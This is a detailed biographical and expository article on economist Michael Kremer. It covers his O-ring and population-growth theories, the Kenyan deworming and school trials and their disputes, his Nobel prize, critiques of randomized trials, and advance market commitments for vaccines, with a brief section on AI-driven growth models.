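# Michael Kremer: career, research and public roles

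## Harvard, Kenya and two theories of growth, 1981 to 1993

Michael Kremer (born 1964) is an American economist who shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics with Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo. He has been chief economist of the World Bank Group since 1 October 2026. The World Bank (2026) had announced his appointment two weeks earlier.

Kremer works in development economics, the study of why some countries are poor and what raises living standards there. The prize was for randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets a programme first, or at all, so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the programme. His earlier theoretical work drew on the notion of a non-rival idea, which one person can use without leaving less of it for others. Crop rotation is non-rival because many farmers can use it at once, whereas an ox can plough for only one farmer at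 a time.

Kremer grew up in Manhattan, Kansas, where both his parents taught at Kansas State University, and he began taking classes there in fifth grade. According to a biography from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he left high school before his senior year to enter Harvard, and graduated in 1985 with a degree in social studies. His senior thesis compared an employment guarantee scheme in India with a food subsidy in Sri Lanka. Kremer told Friedman and Iqbal, in *Michael Kremer’s Nobel Fight Against Global Poverty*, that this work made him think he should spend more time in a developing country.

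He spent the next year as a teacher and administrator at Eshisiru Secondary School in Kakamega District, western Kenya. He caught malaria while he was there, and a return visit on holiday in the 1990s led to his first field experiment. After returning to the United States, he helped found WorldTeach, a nonprofit that sends volunteer teachers to poorer countries, and ran it from 1986 to 1989. He received his doctorate in economics from Harvard in 1992, with a thesis on long-run growth supervised by Robert Barro, Eric Maskin and Greg Mankiw. In August 1993, by then at MIT, Kremer published two papers in the same issue of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one on the very large differences in output between countries and one on the acceleration of population and technology over a million years.

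### The O-ring theory

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) builds a theory of production around the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* and takes its name from the accident. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather at launch made one of them, the O-rings (rubber seals), malfunction. The theory also came partly from Kremer's experience of organizing a training session for WorldTeach volunteers and forgetting to buy toilet paper.

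In the model a product takes n tasks, with one worker to each. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's full value that one can expect to survive that worker's performance of the task. A q of 0.95 may describe someone who does the job perfectly 95 times in 100 and otherwise ruins the product, or someone who always leaves it 5 percent short of perfect; the mathematics treats them alike. Expected output is then

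E(y) = k^α · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ) · n · B

where k is capital such as machines and buildings, α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes a mistake. The part in brackets carries the theory. Skills multiply, and a firm cannot make up for one bad cook by hiring a second.

If a product takes five tasks, a firm with five workers of quality 0.99 keeps 0.99⁵, or 0.95, of the full value, while a firm with five workers of quality 0.95 keeps only 0.77. A four-point difference in each worker's quality becomes an eighteen-point difference in the product's value. The gap widens with more tasks. At fifty tasks, the firms keep 0.61 and 0.08 of the full value.

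Because workers' qualities are multiplied, workers of similar quality also end up in the same firms. For example, two firms with two tasks each might hire from four workers, two of quality 0.9 and two of 0.5. If each firm hires one of each, total output is 2 × 0.45 = 0.90. If one firm hires both good workers and the other hires both poor ones, it is 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06. Bidding for workers leads to the second arrangement. A firm that already has a 0.9 worker gains 0.36 by replacing a 0.5 partner with a 0.9, while a firm that has a 0.5 worker gains only 0.20, so the first firm can always offer more.

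Capital widens the differences in pay. Firms with careful workers rent more machinery, because fewer mistakes will waste it, and the extra machinery makes those workers even more productive. Once capital has adjusted, wages are proportional to q raised to the power n/(1−α). With five tasks and an α of one third, that power is 7.5, and a worker of quality 0.99 earns about 36 percent more than one of 0.95.

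Kremer wanted to explain a much wider gap. Output per head in the United States was then twenty times that of Bangladesh, even after adjusting for price differences. On the same assumptions, American workers would have to be 50% better at every task to produce that gap. With twenty tasks, they would need to be only about 10% better. The theory may also help explain why investors do not put more capital into India, an old puzzle. The economist Robert Lucas had calculated that if differences in physical capital alone explained the income gap between the United States and India, extra capital would yield 58 times as much in India as in the United States. If Indian firms lose more of their output to mistakes, extra capital would not earn those returns.

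The theory also fits many smaller facts. Secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at local branches, which makes sense if the best secretaries work with the best bankers. Rich countries specialize in aircraft and poor ones in textiles, because firms will pay more to avoid errors when a product involves more tasks. When production runs in stages, the most skilled workers belong at the end, where a mistake destroys the most valuable input, and countries with less skilled workers concentrate on raw materials. Kremer's example was El Salvador, which had a twelfth of Canada's arable land per person but got 19 percent of its output from agriculture, compared with Canada's 3 percent.

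Bottlenecks greatly reduce output. Halving the quality of every worker in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, cuts output by 75 percent. The reward for skill in all the other tasks falls by the same proportion, so people in those tasks have less reason to train.

In Kremer's model, skilled workers have a reason to migrate when colleagues of equal skill are scarce where they live. A worker with a skill level of 0.9 who can find only a partner at 0.5 shares an output of 0.45, while two workers at 0.9 share 0.81. If every worker could find equally skilled colleagues, pay would depend only on one's own skill and the cost of capital, and an able engineer would have no particular reason to leave a poor country. Kremer used this reasoning to explain why educated people move from the countryside to cities, where a larger population offers closer matches. Fred Astaire, from Omaha,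 and Ginger Rogers, from Independence, Missouri, met in New York. Other economists have since applied the same reasoning to skilled people who leave poor countries.

In the second half of the paper, employers cannot observe skill directly. They see only a test score, which measures skill with some error, so they base pay partly on the score and partly on what they know of the average worker. One person's schooling then raises the return on everyone else's. People invest too little in schooling because some of the benefit goes to others. A small subsidy has a magnified effect because the people it draws into education raise the return for the rest. If this feedback is strong enough, two countries that start out identical can end up with quite different levels of schooling.

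Kremer did not test the theory against rivals. As evidence he listed ten broad facts about wages, firms and trade, and he granted that each could have several causes. The prediction of large income gaps also depends on the exact form of the equation. If there are diminishing returns to the skill of the workforce as a whole, good workers still pair with good workers, but differences in skill lead to smaller rather than larger differences in pay. Kremer thought it was an empirical question which case applies, and that the answer presumably varies by industry. The pairing result also has exceptions. Where one worker serves as a backup for another, as in a cockpit, the best arrangement pairs the strongest with the weakest.

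The idea has nevertheless lasted, and its use has spread beyond factories. In *Michael Kremer's Approach To Economics*, Ogden (2026) applied it to foreign aid after deep cuts to the American and British aid agencies. He saw the cuts as a sign of how fragile the chain from gathering evidence to using it had been.

### The population-and-ideas model

The O-ring theory takes technology largely as given. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Kremer examined where technology comes from and combined two views of population that usually lead to opposite conclusions. Thomas Malthus had held that population grows until it reaches the limit of what people can produce. Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon had argued that more people means more potential inventors.

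The model begins with output:

Y = A · p^α · T^(1−α)

Here A is the level of technology, p is population, T is land, and α again lies between 0 and 1. The amount of land is fixed, so each additional person adds less output than the one before. If T is set to 1, income per person is A · p^(α−1), which falls as population rises.

Next comes Malthus. Above some level of income population grows, and below it population shrinks. This level need not be bare physical subsistence, but it plays that role. Kremer first assumes that the adjustment is immediate, so that income never leaves the subsistence level and population is simply the number of people that the current technology can support. A better plough brings more people and leaves nobody richer. In terms of growth rates,

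growth rate of population = growth rate of technology / (1−α)

The last step uses non-rivalry. An invention costs the same whether a hundred people will use it or a hundred million. If each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everybody can use them all. Technology therefore grows at the rate g · p, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the two together,

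growth rate of population = g · p / (1−α)

This is much faster than exponential growth, in which the rate stays constant and every doubling takes equally long. Here the rate doubles whenever population does, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Kremer estimated that each billion people add about half a percentage point to the yearly growth rate. By that estimate, population should take about 95 years to grow from one billion to two, about 48 from two to four, and about 24 from four to eight. In the population series he used, growth from two billion to four took about 44 years, from around 1930 to the mid-1970s.

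This does not mean that populous countries should be rich, because ideas cross borders, if sometimes slowly. Kremer's example was Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but had the education and institutions to use inventions from everywhere. The relation between population and ideas should hold for the world as a whole, or for regions with no contact with each other, and Kremer tested both cases.

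Kremer used estimates of world population that run from 125,000 people in one million BC to 5.3 billion in 1990. If technology had advanced independently of population, regressing population growth on population would give a coefficient of zero. The coefficient was 0.52 percentage points per billion people, with a standard error of 0.03 and an intercept close to zero, and population accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. Three other published population series also gave a significant positive relation.

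A regression like this depends heavily on the last few centuries, when the numbers are largest. As a check, Kremer compared average growth rates over long periods. Population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent from then to the year 1, and by 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. Growth was accelerating well before the industrial revolution.

The second test compares regions that were cut off from one another at the end of the ice age. Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted, and the rising sea flooded the land bridges that had joined the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island. If the regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should have advanced faster. When Columbus's voyages renewed contact, the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas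 came next, with the cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, and then Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On Flinders Island, with 680 square kilometres of land, the last inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population had no effect on technology, the chance of the four regions that were still inhabited ranking in order of land area would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

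Kremer also calculated what population densities the model would give for 1500, choosing the constant g/(1−α) so that the Old World came out right.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

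The fit is decent for Australia and Tasmania but poor for the Americas, which held about six times as many people as the model predicts. The constant is also about six times as large as the one from the world population series. Kremer suggested several reasons, among them an underestimate of the starting population and the inclusion of sub-Saharan Africa in the Old World, though it had little contact with the rest. Five regions are too few to separate the effect of population from other advantages of a large landmass. The ordering of the regions is stronger evidence than their densities, because there would be no reason to expect it if invention did not depend on population.

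Taken literally, the equation implies that population will reach infinity on a definite date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had extrapolated that date, presumably as a joke, to be Friday, 13 November 2026. The date has passed, and population growth began to slow long before it.

Kremer accounted for the slowdown by dropping the assumption that population adjusts at once. Because people can multiply only so fast, population eventually fails to keep pace as technology speeds up, and income per person starts to rise. Rising income increases population growth when incomes are low but reduces it when they are high, because parents' time, especially women's, becomes more valuable and education lowers fertility. Prosperity is therefore enough to make population growth peak and decline, without famine or environmental collapse.

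A second difficulty was that technological progress had not sped up since the Second World War, though population had more than doubled. Kremer adopted a more general equation from the economist Charles Jones, in which each further percentage gain in technology can take more research than the last. With suitable values, it matched both the ancient acceleration and the steady growth of recent decades. Kremer thought economists should measure the benefits of population growth as well as its costs, but he did not present the model as a case for larger families, since it leaves out exhaustible resources and any final limit to technology.

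### AI workers in place of population

In Kremer's account, the loop between people and ideas weakened when richer parents began to have fewer children. Several writers on AI have asked what would happen if machines could do the work of the missing people. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) applied Kremer's approach to the value of world output since 10,000 BC instead of population, and allowed for random shocks such as plagues and wars. In the best-fitting model, output went to infinity, with a median date of 2047. Roodman treated this as a paradox rather than a forecast, and noted that growth since 1990 had been slower than the model predicted.

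Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explicitly added AI to the feedback loop between population and ideas. For most of history, more ideas made it possible to feed more people, who had more ideas. With sufficiently capable AI, more ideas would make more AI systems affordable, and those systems would produce more ideas. Davidson defined explosive growth as a rise in world output of over 30 percent a year, and gave it a probability of about 30 percent this century, conditional on such AI. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, used hardware prices and an estimate of the computation a human brain performs to estimate that an AI worker would cost roughly $15,000. At that price, growth would pass 30 percent a year if the economy reinvested about a fifth of its output, even with no further technological progress.

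One objection is that ideas are getting harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this, and use an estimate for the American economy on which 1 percent more research effort raises productivity by only about 0.32 percent in the long run. Growth still accelerates in their model if a 1 percent increase in capital, which now includes AI workers, directly raises output by more than 0.68 percent. This condition is fairly easy to meet if AI can replace labour throughout the economy, but much harder if some essential tasks are hard to automate, or if land and energy run short. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at only about even.

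The other objection concerns Kremer's data. Much of the ancient population series is informed guesswork, and the compilers of the main source, as Roodman quotes them, joked that they had "not often" pulled numbers out of the sky. A commenter on *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, an online summary of Davidson's work, had written a master's thesis on Kremer's paper using radiocarbon dates instead of those estimates. The commenter reported that the link between more people and faster growth did not seem to hold. A forum comment is weak evidence, but the objection is reasonable, and it applies most to projections like Roodman's, which extend a historical curve. Erdil and Besiroglu find their own argument persuasive even if the model describes history poorly, because it requires only that AI can substitute for workers and that investment can produce more AI.

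## Field experiments in Kenya and the Nobel prize, 1993 to 2019

Kremer wrote his two 1993 papers alone, using data that others had collected. Within a year he had begun work on field experiments in Kenya, which needed partners there and years of new data. He was then at MIT, where he was a postdoctoral fellow in 1992, an assistant professor from 1993 and a full professor from 1998. He moved to Harvard in 1999 and became its Gates Professor of Developing Societies in 2003.

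### The first trials

In the summer of 1994 Kremer went back to western Kenya to visit friends. One of them, Paul Lipeyah, had just joined a charity, International Child Support, and needed to choose seven schools for a child sponsorship programme. Kremer told Ogden that he suggested picking fourteen schools and drawing lots, so that the seven not chosen could serve as a comparison group. Lipeyah's boss, Chip Bury, agreed. The deworming trial came four years later, though some accounts, including Wikipedia's, begin with it.

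The sponsorship money paid for uniforms, textbooks and new classrooms. Kremer reported in *Randomized Evaluations of Educational Programs in Developing Countries* (2003) that fewer pupils dropped out of the seven winning schools, and that after five years their pupils had completed about 15 percent more schooling. So many children transferred from nearby schools that classes grew by half.

American researchers had already run randomized trials of social policies such as health insurance and job training, and another team had run one of radio mathematics lessons in Nicaragua. But the trials of the 1970s mostly evaluated large government programmes, one at a time. In his Nobel lecture, *Experimentation, Innovation, and Economics* (2019), Kremer explained why working with a charity was quicker. Nobody expected a charity to serve a whole country at once, and it could change its programme from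 year to year. Research budgets often paid for the programme itself, so the next trial did not have to wait for government funding.

The charity then turned to textbooks. Economists disagreed about whether schools in poor countries mainly needed more resources or better incentives for teachers, but even those who doubted the value of extra spending made an exception for textbooks. Kenya had about one textbook for every 17 pupils. Paul Glewwe, Kremer and Sylvie Moulin compared schools that received books with schools that did not and found no effect on average test scores, though they had expected gains at least as large as earlier, non-randomized studies had suggested. Only the pupils who had done best before the books arrived gained substantially.

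The books were in English, the third language of most pupils in these schools. Teachers and heads also had little reason to worry about children who could not follow, because parents and officials judged schools by the few pupils who passed the examination for secondary school. Kremer and his colleagues thought of this explanation after seeing the average result, so their finding about the best pupils is weaker evidence for it than if they had predicted that finding, but later trials supported the explanation. In India, Banerjee, Duflo and two colleagues found large gains from matching lessons to what each child already knew. In Kenya, Duflo, Pascaline Dupas and Kremer found that dividing classes by initial achievement helped pupils at every level, including the weakest.

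*Retrospective vs. Prospective Analyses of School Inputs* (2004), by Glewwe, Kremer, Moulin and Eric Zitzewitz, compared randomized and non-randomized estimates of how flip charts affected test scores in Kenyan schools. In schools that already owned charts, pupils scored up to 20 percent of a standard deviation higher in the subjects the charts covered than pupils elsewhere, and adjusting for the schools' other equipment did not shrink the gap. The economists then studied 178 schools, half of which had been randomly chosen to receive charts, and found no evidence that the charts raised scores. Schools that acquire flip charts on their own presumably differ from others in unrecorded ways, such as how hard the head teacher works.

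### The deworming trial

Intestinal worms spread through eggs in human faeces, and heavy infections leave children anaemic and weak. Deworming drugs are safe and cost less than a dollar per child per year. Testing a child for worms costs far more, so treating everybody is cheaper where infection is common. In Busia, the district where Kremer worked, over 90 percent of schoolchildren had worms, and more than a third had moderate or heavy infections.

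International Child Support began a deworming programme there in 1998, in 75 primary schools with more than 32,000 pupils. It could not afford to start everywhere at once, so Kremer and the economist Edward Miguel used the delay as an experiment, with three groups of 25 schools. The first group received free drugs and health lessons from 1998, the second from 1999 and the third from 2001. The second and third groups served as the comparison in the first year, and only the third did in the second year. To form the groups, the researchers listed the schools by area and then by number of pupils, and put every third school in the same group. This was not strictly random, but it should be nearly as good as a lottery, since a school's place on such a list has little to do with how many of its pupils have worms.

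A more obvious design, giving pills to some pupils in each school and comparing them with their classmates, would have understated the benefits. A child who has taken the pills stops passing on worm eggs, so untreated classmates have fewer worms as well. This effect on people whom the programme did not treat is called a spillover. In Busia, attendance was 5.5 percentage points higher in the treatment schools than in the comparison schools, and pupils in treatment schools who had not taken the pills gained 5.6 points. A comparison between classmates would therefore have found almost no effect on attendance.

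Miguel and Kremer published their results in 2004. Absence had fallen by about a quarter, and Harvard Magazine's *Translating Evidence Into Action In International Development* (2015) put the cost at $3.50 for an extra year of schooling. Test scores did not improve. The textbook trial suggests one possible reason, which is that more days at school may not help a child much if the lessons are designed for other students.

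Kremer also studied the effect of charging for medicine at the same schools. The charity, like many aid organizations in the 1990s, believed that people should pay a little for health products so that programmes could sustain themselves and the products would go to those who needed them most. In 2001 it asked parents at a random half of the schools in the first two groups for a contribution of less than 40 cents per child. The share of pupils taking the drugs fell from 75 percent to 18 percent. The deworming results also led to a charity, Deworm the World.

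### The dispute over deworming

In 2015 epidemiologists at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine published two reanalyses of the Busia data. In the first, Alexander Aiken and colleagues repeated the original calculations and corrected the mistakes they found. The most important was a coding error in the estimates for neighbouring schools. *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* (Hicks, Kremer and Miguel, 2015) compares the original and corrected figures. The changes below are in percentage points, and "infection" means a moderate or heavy infection.

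| Comparison | Infection, original | Infection, corrected | Attendance, original | Attendance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment schools against comparison schools | −25 | −31 | +5.5 | +5.5 |
| Untreated pupils in treatment schools | −12 | −18 | +5.6 | +5.6 |
| Schools up to 3 km away | −11 | −9 | +2.9 | +2.3 |
| Schools 3 to 6 km away | −10 | −5 (not significant) | −1 (not significant) | −4 (not significant) |

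The effects inside the treatment schools remained, as did most of the benefit to schools within 3 km, but the claim that the benefit reached 6 km was not supported. Taken literally, the last figure would mean that deworming one school lowered attendance at another a few kilometres away. It is more likely to be noise, but it leaves the total effect on the district less certain than the effect on the schools that received the drugs.

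The second reanalysis, *Re-analysis of health and educational impacts of a school-based deworming programme* (Davey, Aiken and colleagues, 2015), raised more doubts about the original findings. It used statistical methods more familiar in medicine, and the strength of the evidence on attendance depended on the method. Combining the two years gave strong evidence, with the odds of a pupil attending 1.82 times as high in treatment schools. Examination results again showed no improvement. Davey and colleagues concluded that the trial gave some evidence of better attendance, but with a high risk of bias. They worried, among other things, that the number of attendance checks might be linked both to attendance and to whether a school was receiving treatment, which could distort a comparison across years in which schools changed groups.

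In reply, Hicks and colleagues objected to four choices. The epidemiologists had split one two-year trial into two one-year trials, which made it much harder to detect any effect. They had given every school equal weight, so a child in a large school counted for less than a child in a small one. They had counted some months before the treatment began as treated, and they had ignored spillovers. According to the reply, the attendance effect lost statistical significance only when several of these choices were combined. In one check, Kremer and his co-authors, who were defending their own work, dropped the second group of schools, the only one to change status during the trial, and compared the first group with the third. Attendance was still 5.9 points higher with treatment, and chance alone would produce a gap that large 3.6 percent of the time.

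That deals fairly well with the concern about schools changing groups. It does not separate the effect of the pills from the effect of the health lessons that came with them, or rule out that pupils or teachers behaved differently because they knew they were in the programme.

The wider medical evidence was also less favourable. A 2015 review by Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research, found that treating children known to have worms might help them. It also found "substantial evidence" that treating all children in an area does not improve average nutrition, school performance or survival, as quoted in *Cochrane Reviews on Deworming and the Right to a Healthy, Worm-Free Life* (de Silva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2015). A 2019 Campbell Collaboration review, *Mass deworming for improving health and cognition of children*, pooled individual records of nearly 32,000 participants in 19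 trials and found little average effect on nutrition or cognition, though children with heavier infections may have benefited more.

Kremer and his co-authors complained that the 2015 Cochrane review left out the studies with the longest follow-up, some because they were still unpublished. One of these was Ozier (2018), *Exploiting Externalities to Estimate the Long-Term Effects of Early Childhood Deworming*, which studied children in the Busia communities who had been too young for school when the programme began. Ten years later, they did better on cognitive tests by the equivalent of at least half a year of schooling, although they had benefited only from other people's treatment.

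The two sides' estimates are now close, at least for weight. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023), which includes a history of the dispute, compares Cochrane's 2019 estimate with a rival one. Cochrane put the average gain from mass treatment at 0.11 kg, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.24. The rival estimate was 0.13 kg, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.24. The estimates differ by 20 grams, but only Cochrane's interval includes zero. The remaining disagreement is partly about how to decide whether to treat. A gain this small would not justify an expensive treatment, but it may justify one that costs under a dollar. Croke, Hamory and colleagues, including Kremer and Miguel, calculated in *Meta-analysis and public policy* (2024) that mass treatment improves health on average and is worth its cost.

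### Twenty years later

From 2003 a survey team followed about 7,500 of the Busia pupils, including those who had moved elsewhere in Kenya or abroad. *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming* (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2021) compared pupils from the first two groups of schools with those from the third. Because the third group also received the drugs later, the comparison measures the effect of about 2.4 extra years of treatment. In the last round the team reached 84 percent of those still alive, with similar rates in both groups.

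Fifteen to twenty years after treatment, people in the treatment group lived in households that consumed 14 percent more per person, or $305 a year after adjusting for prices. The standard error is $159, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 29 percent. In the twenty-year data alone, the consumption gain was 10 percent and not statistically significant. Individual earnings over the whole period were 6.5 percent higher, also not significant. The clearest change was in people's work. The treatment group spent almost two more hours a week in jobs outside farming, and more of them lived in towns.

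The gains were also very uneven. Men's households consumed $513 more per person and women's only $89 more, though the difference between the sexes was within the margin of error. Those who had been over 12 when the programme began gained $886, while the estimate for younger pupils was slightly negative. Before analysing the last round, the researchers had recorded that they expected little difference by age. They later suggested that treatment made a larger difference for older pupils because many of those in the third group had left school before any pills arrived. This is plausible, but it would be more convincing if another trial had found the same pattern. The smaller gain for women is puzzling because they had gained more schooling than men. Hamory and colleagues pointed to the hours that women in Busia spend on housework and childcare, which leave less time for paid work.

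Hamory and colleagues estimated the return on deworming at 37 percent a year, using a method they considered conservative. The uncertainty about consumption also affects that figure. But the pills are so cheap that even a much smaller gain would cover their cost.

The newest evidence concerns the pupils' own children. Walker, Asman and colleagues (2026), in *Intergenerational Child Mortality Impacts of Deworming*, used the birth histories of about 10,000 children. Among those whose parents came from the comparison schools, 74 in 1,000 died before age five. The rate was 17 per 1,000 lower (23 percent) for children of parents from the treatment schools, with a standard error of 7 per 1,000. Other methods of calculation gave reductions of 14 to 21 per 1,000. The fall in deaths before age one was smaller and could be due to chance. In an earlier version of the study, Walker, Huang and colleagues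 (2023) attributed the lower mortality to causes including better education and living standards, later births and more use of health care.

Lane, summarizing two outside evaluations of the mortality study in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, reported that the evaluators generally found the study credible, and that a benefit of this size could change how deworming compares with measures such as bed nets. In the schools where parents had to pay in 2001, however, later child mortality was about 15 per 1,000 higher than in the other treatment schools. Some harm from the fee is consistent with deworming reducing mortality, because fewer pupils took the drugs that year, but it is hard to explain why one year of low take-up would cancel almost all the benefit of two or three extra years of treatment.

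### The 2019 prize

In October 2019 Kremer, Banerjee and Duflo received equal shares of the economics prize "for their experimental approach to alleviating global poverty". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credited Kremer and his colleagues with showing how powerful the approach was through the school trials in western Kenya in the mid-1990s. Banerjee and Duflo, often with Kremer, soon carried out similar studies on other questions and in other countries, including India. Kremer said in his Nobel lecture that he and his students and colleagues had built a local research operation in Busia from nothing, while Banerjee and Duflo, with others at the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, had helped to organize such work around the world. The three laureates gave the prize money to the Weiss Fund, which pays for research in development economics.

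### The case against randomized trials

The Nobel Prize's profile, *Michael Kremer*, describes the laureates' method as dividing the problem of global poverty into smaller, more manageable questions. The development economist Lant Pritchett objects to dividing the problem this way. In a passage in *RCTs vs. intuition*, he argued that anyone who really wanted to study poverty would ask why it had fallen in some countries and periods and not in others, and would discover that anti-poverty programmes had very little to do with it. He concluded that people who devote themselves to testing charities' programmes are choosing not to study global poverty.

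Kremer had begun with Pritchett's kind of question in his 1993 growth papers. He argued in his Nobel lecture that practical questions often lead to larger ones that economists had overlooked. The textbook trial began with a shortage of books and led to the conclusion that the school system served its best pupils and neglected the rest. In another trial, a charity encased springs in concrete, which cut an indicator of faecal contamination by two-thirds and diarrhoea by a quarter. This trial led to a question about property, because many economists would expect landowners to make such improvements themselves if they could charge for the water. But Kremer and his colleagues measured how much farther people would walk to a cleaner spring, and estimated from this that they would pay very little for one. In their model, private ownership made drinking water worse, because people turned to streams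 and lakes, which were free but dirtier.

Ogden answered more bluntly that critics call the questions small, but few economists who study big ones can claim to have saved 4 million lives. That number comes from a modelling study of free bed nets in sub-Saharan Africa between 2000 and 2015, and it estimates the effect of the nets rather than of the research. Trials helped to persuade governments and donors to stop charging for nets, but nobody knows how many nets would have been free without the trials. Even a small share of 4 million lives would be a good return on research. Pritchett's objection still stands on one point, because saving those lives would not explain why some countries grow rich.

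Angus Deaton, who won the economics prize in 2015, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018) that an estimate holds only for the people in the trial, who are often those it was convenient to study. Applying it to anyone else requires a separate argument about why the treatment worked, which the trial alone does not supply. In the Busia deworming trial, for example, nine in ten pupils had worms, but the World Health Organization recommends mass treatment wherever more than two in ten do. A programme near that threshold would treat many more children without worms.

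Kremer answered that researchers learn from a series of trials rather than from any single one. A later team can change one part of a programme or try the programme in another place. The finding on prices has held up well in repeated trials, with small charges sharply reducing the use of several preventive health products in several countries. Evidence on adult incomes after deworming is much more limited because the experimental evidence comes almost entirely from Busia.

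Kremer also rejected the idea that trials replace theory. He, Duflo and Jonathan Robinson asked Kenyan farmers why they used so little fertilizer. The farmers said that it was profitable and that they meant to buy some next season, but had no money left when the time came. That sounded like procrastination, and an existing model of such behavior implied that a small discount offered briefly just after the harvest should work as well as a much larger one later. A randomized trial confirmed this prediction. Using theory and trials together in this way is close to what Deaton and Cartwright ask for, and Deaton (2019) allowed that supporters and critics of trials had learned from one another to some extent.

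They still differ over how much weight a trial deserves. Deaton regards it as one technique among many, and has called the belief in a gold standard "magical thinking". A writer in *The limits of RCTs in international development*, an online discussion of these views, replied that this treats experiments as no better than correlations. The flip chart research supports that reply, because a careful non-experimental comparison found a benefit that disappeared when schools were chosen at random to get the charts.

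Kremer and his colleagues found another weakness themselves while studying clean water in Kenya. Households that interviewers visited more often were more likely to put chlorine in their water, so the surveys changed the behaviour they were meant to measure. With more than a dozen other researchers, Kremer found the same effect in other countries and for other programmes. They recommended using administrative records where possible, and otherwise surveying more people less often.

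## Vaccine contracts, nonprofits and an innovation fund, 2000 to 2026

The pills in the deworming trial were cheap and already on the market. Malaria killed far more African children than worms did, but there was no vaccine, and drug companies had little reason to develop one. From about 2000, Kremer worked on ways to pay for products like a malaria vaccine. He also helped start organizations that delivered some of what the trials had tested.

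### The hold-up problem

A vaccine maker spends much of its money before it sells any doses. Suppose that research and a factory cost $500 million, and that each dose then costs $2 to make. The firm will invest only if it expects a price well above $2. Once the factory is running, though, the firm would do better to sell at $2.10 than to sell nothing, and a government buying for a whole country can hold out for that price. A firm that expects this builds too small a factory or none at all, which economists call the hold-up problem.

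Vaccines for poor countries have further difficulties, one being that a vaccinated child also protects neighbours who pay nothing. Many small African countries would benefit from a malaria vaccine, but no single government has a reason to pay enough to reward the inventor, as Kremer explained in Conversations with Tyler's *Michael Kremer on Economists as Founders* (2020). A patent lets the inventor charge more, but then fewer people get the vaccine.

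In the 1990s, Kremer first proposed that governments buy patents and let anyone make the product. He told Conversations with Tyler that he liked the idea academically, but that it "didn't really go anywhere politically". He suspected that drug companies were attached to the patent system and did not want to weaken its legitimacy, but were used to selling their products to governments.

In the book *Strong Medicine* (2004), Kremer and his wife, the economist Rachel Glennerster, proposed an advance market commitment (AMC), a contract that left patents in place. Donors would make a binding promise to add money to the price of a new vaccine if it met set standards. In return, the firm would keep its own price close to the cost of production. The added money would repay the firm's research costs, and donors could not withdraw it after the firm had built its factory. If nobody developed the vaccine,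 donors would pay nothing. Recipient countries would pay a small share of the price, which would protect donors from paying for a vaccine that passed its technical tests but that nobody wanted.

An advance market commitment (AMC) works only if donors can describe the product beforehand. Kremer gave the Post-it Note as an example of a product an AMC would not suit, because nobody knew they needed it until it existed.

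### The pneumococcal contract

A working group co-chaired by Kremer at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, turned the idea into a detailed proposal in 2005. The group recommended AMCs both for vaccines that were far off, such as one for malaria, and for vaccines closer to completion, such as one for pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The World Health Organization estimated that pneumococcus was killing more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. Donors chose only pneumococcus, which Kremer attributed partly to politicians wanting a quick win and partly to lobbying by firms whose products were nearly ready.

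In 2007 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. The contract opened two years later under Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines. Gavi set a target of 200 million doses a year. A firm that joined had to supply a share of that target for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return it received the same share of the $1.5 billion, paid as an extra $3.50 on each early dose until the share ran out.

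The first two contracts, with GSK and Pfizer, were each for 30 million doses a year, 15 percent of the target. Each firm was therefore due 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. This extra payment covered about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the 300 million that each firm would supply over ten years. The firm received $7 per dose for these and up to $3.50 per dose for the rest, an average of $4.25 if the rest sold at $3.50.

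Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, recommended linking the fund to promised capacity. If donors only paid a bonus on each dose, a firm with no competitors could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund. At $3.50 a dose, $1.5 billion would cover the bonus on about 430 million doses. A factory making 200 million doses a year would use up the fund in just over two years, and one making 30 million would take about fourteen, but the firm would receive the same total bonus either way.

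The contracts listed in Gavi's *1st supply agreements* show how the supply grew and the price fell.

| Year signed | Firms | Doses promised per year | Price per dose at signing | Money from the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | GSK and Pfizer | 60 million | $3.50 | $450 million |
| 2011 | GSK and Pfizer | 36 million | $3.50 | $270 million |
| 2013 | GSK and Pfizer | 50 million | $3.40 | $375 million |
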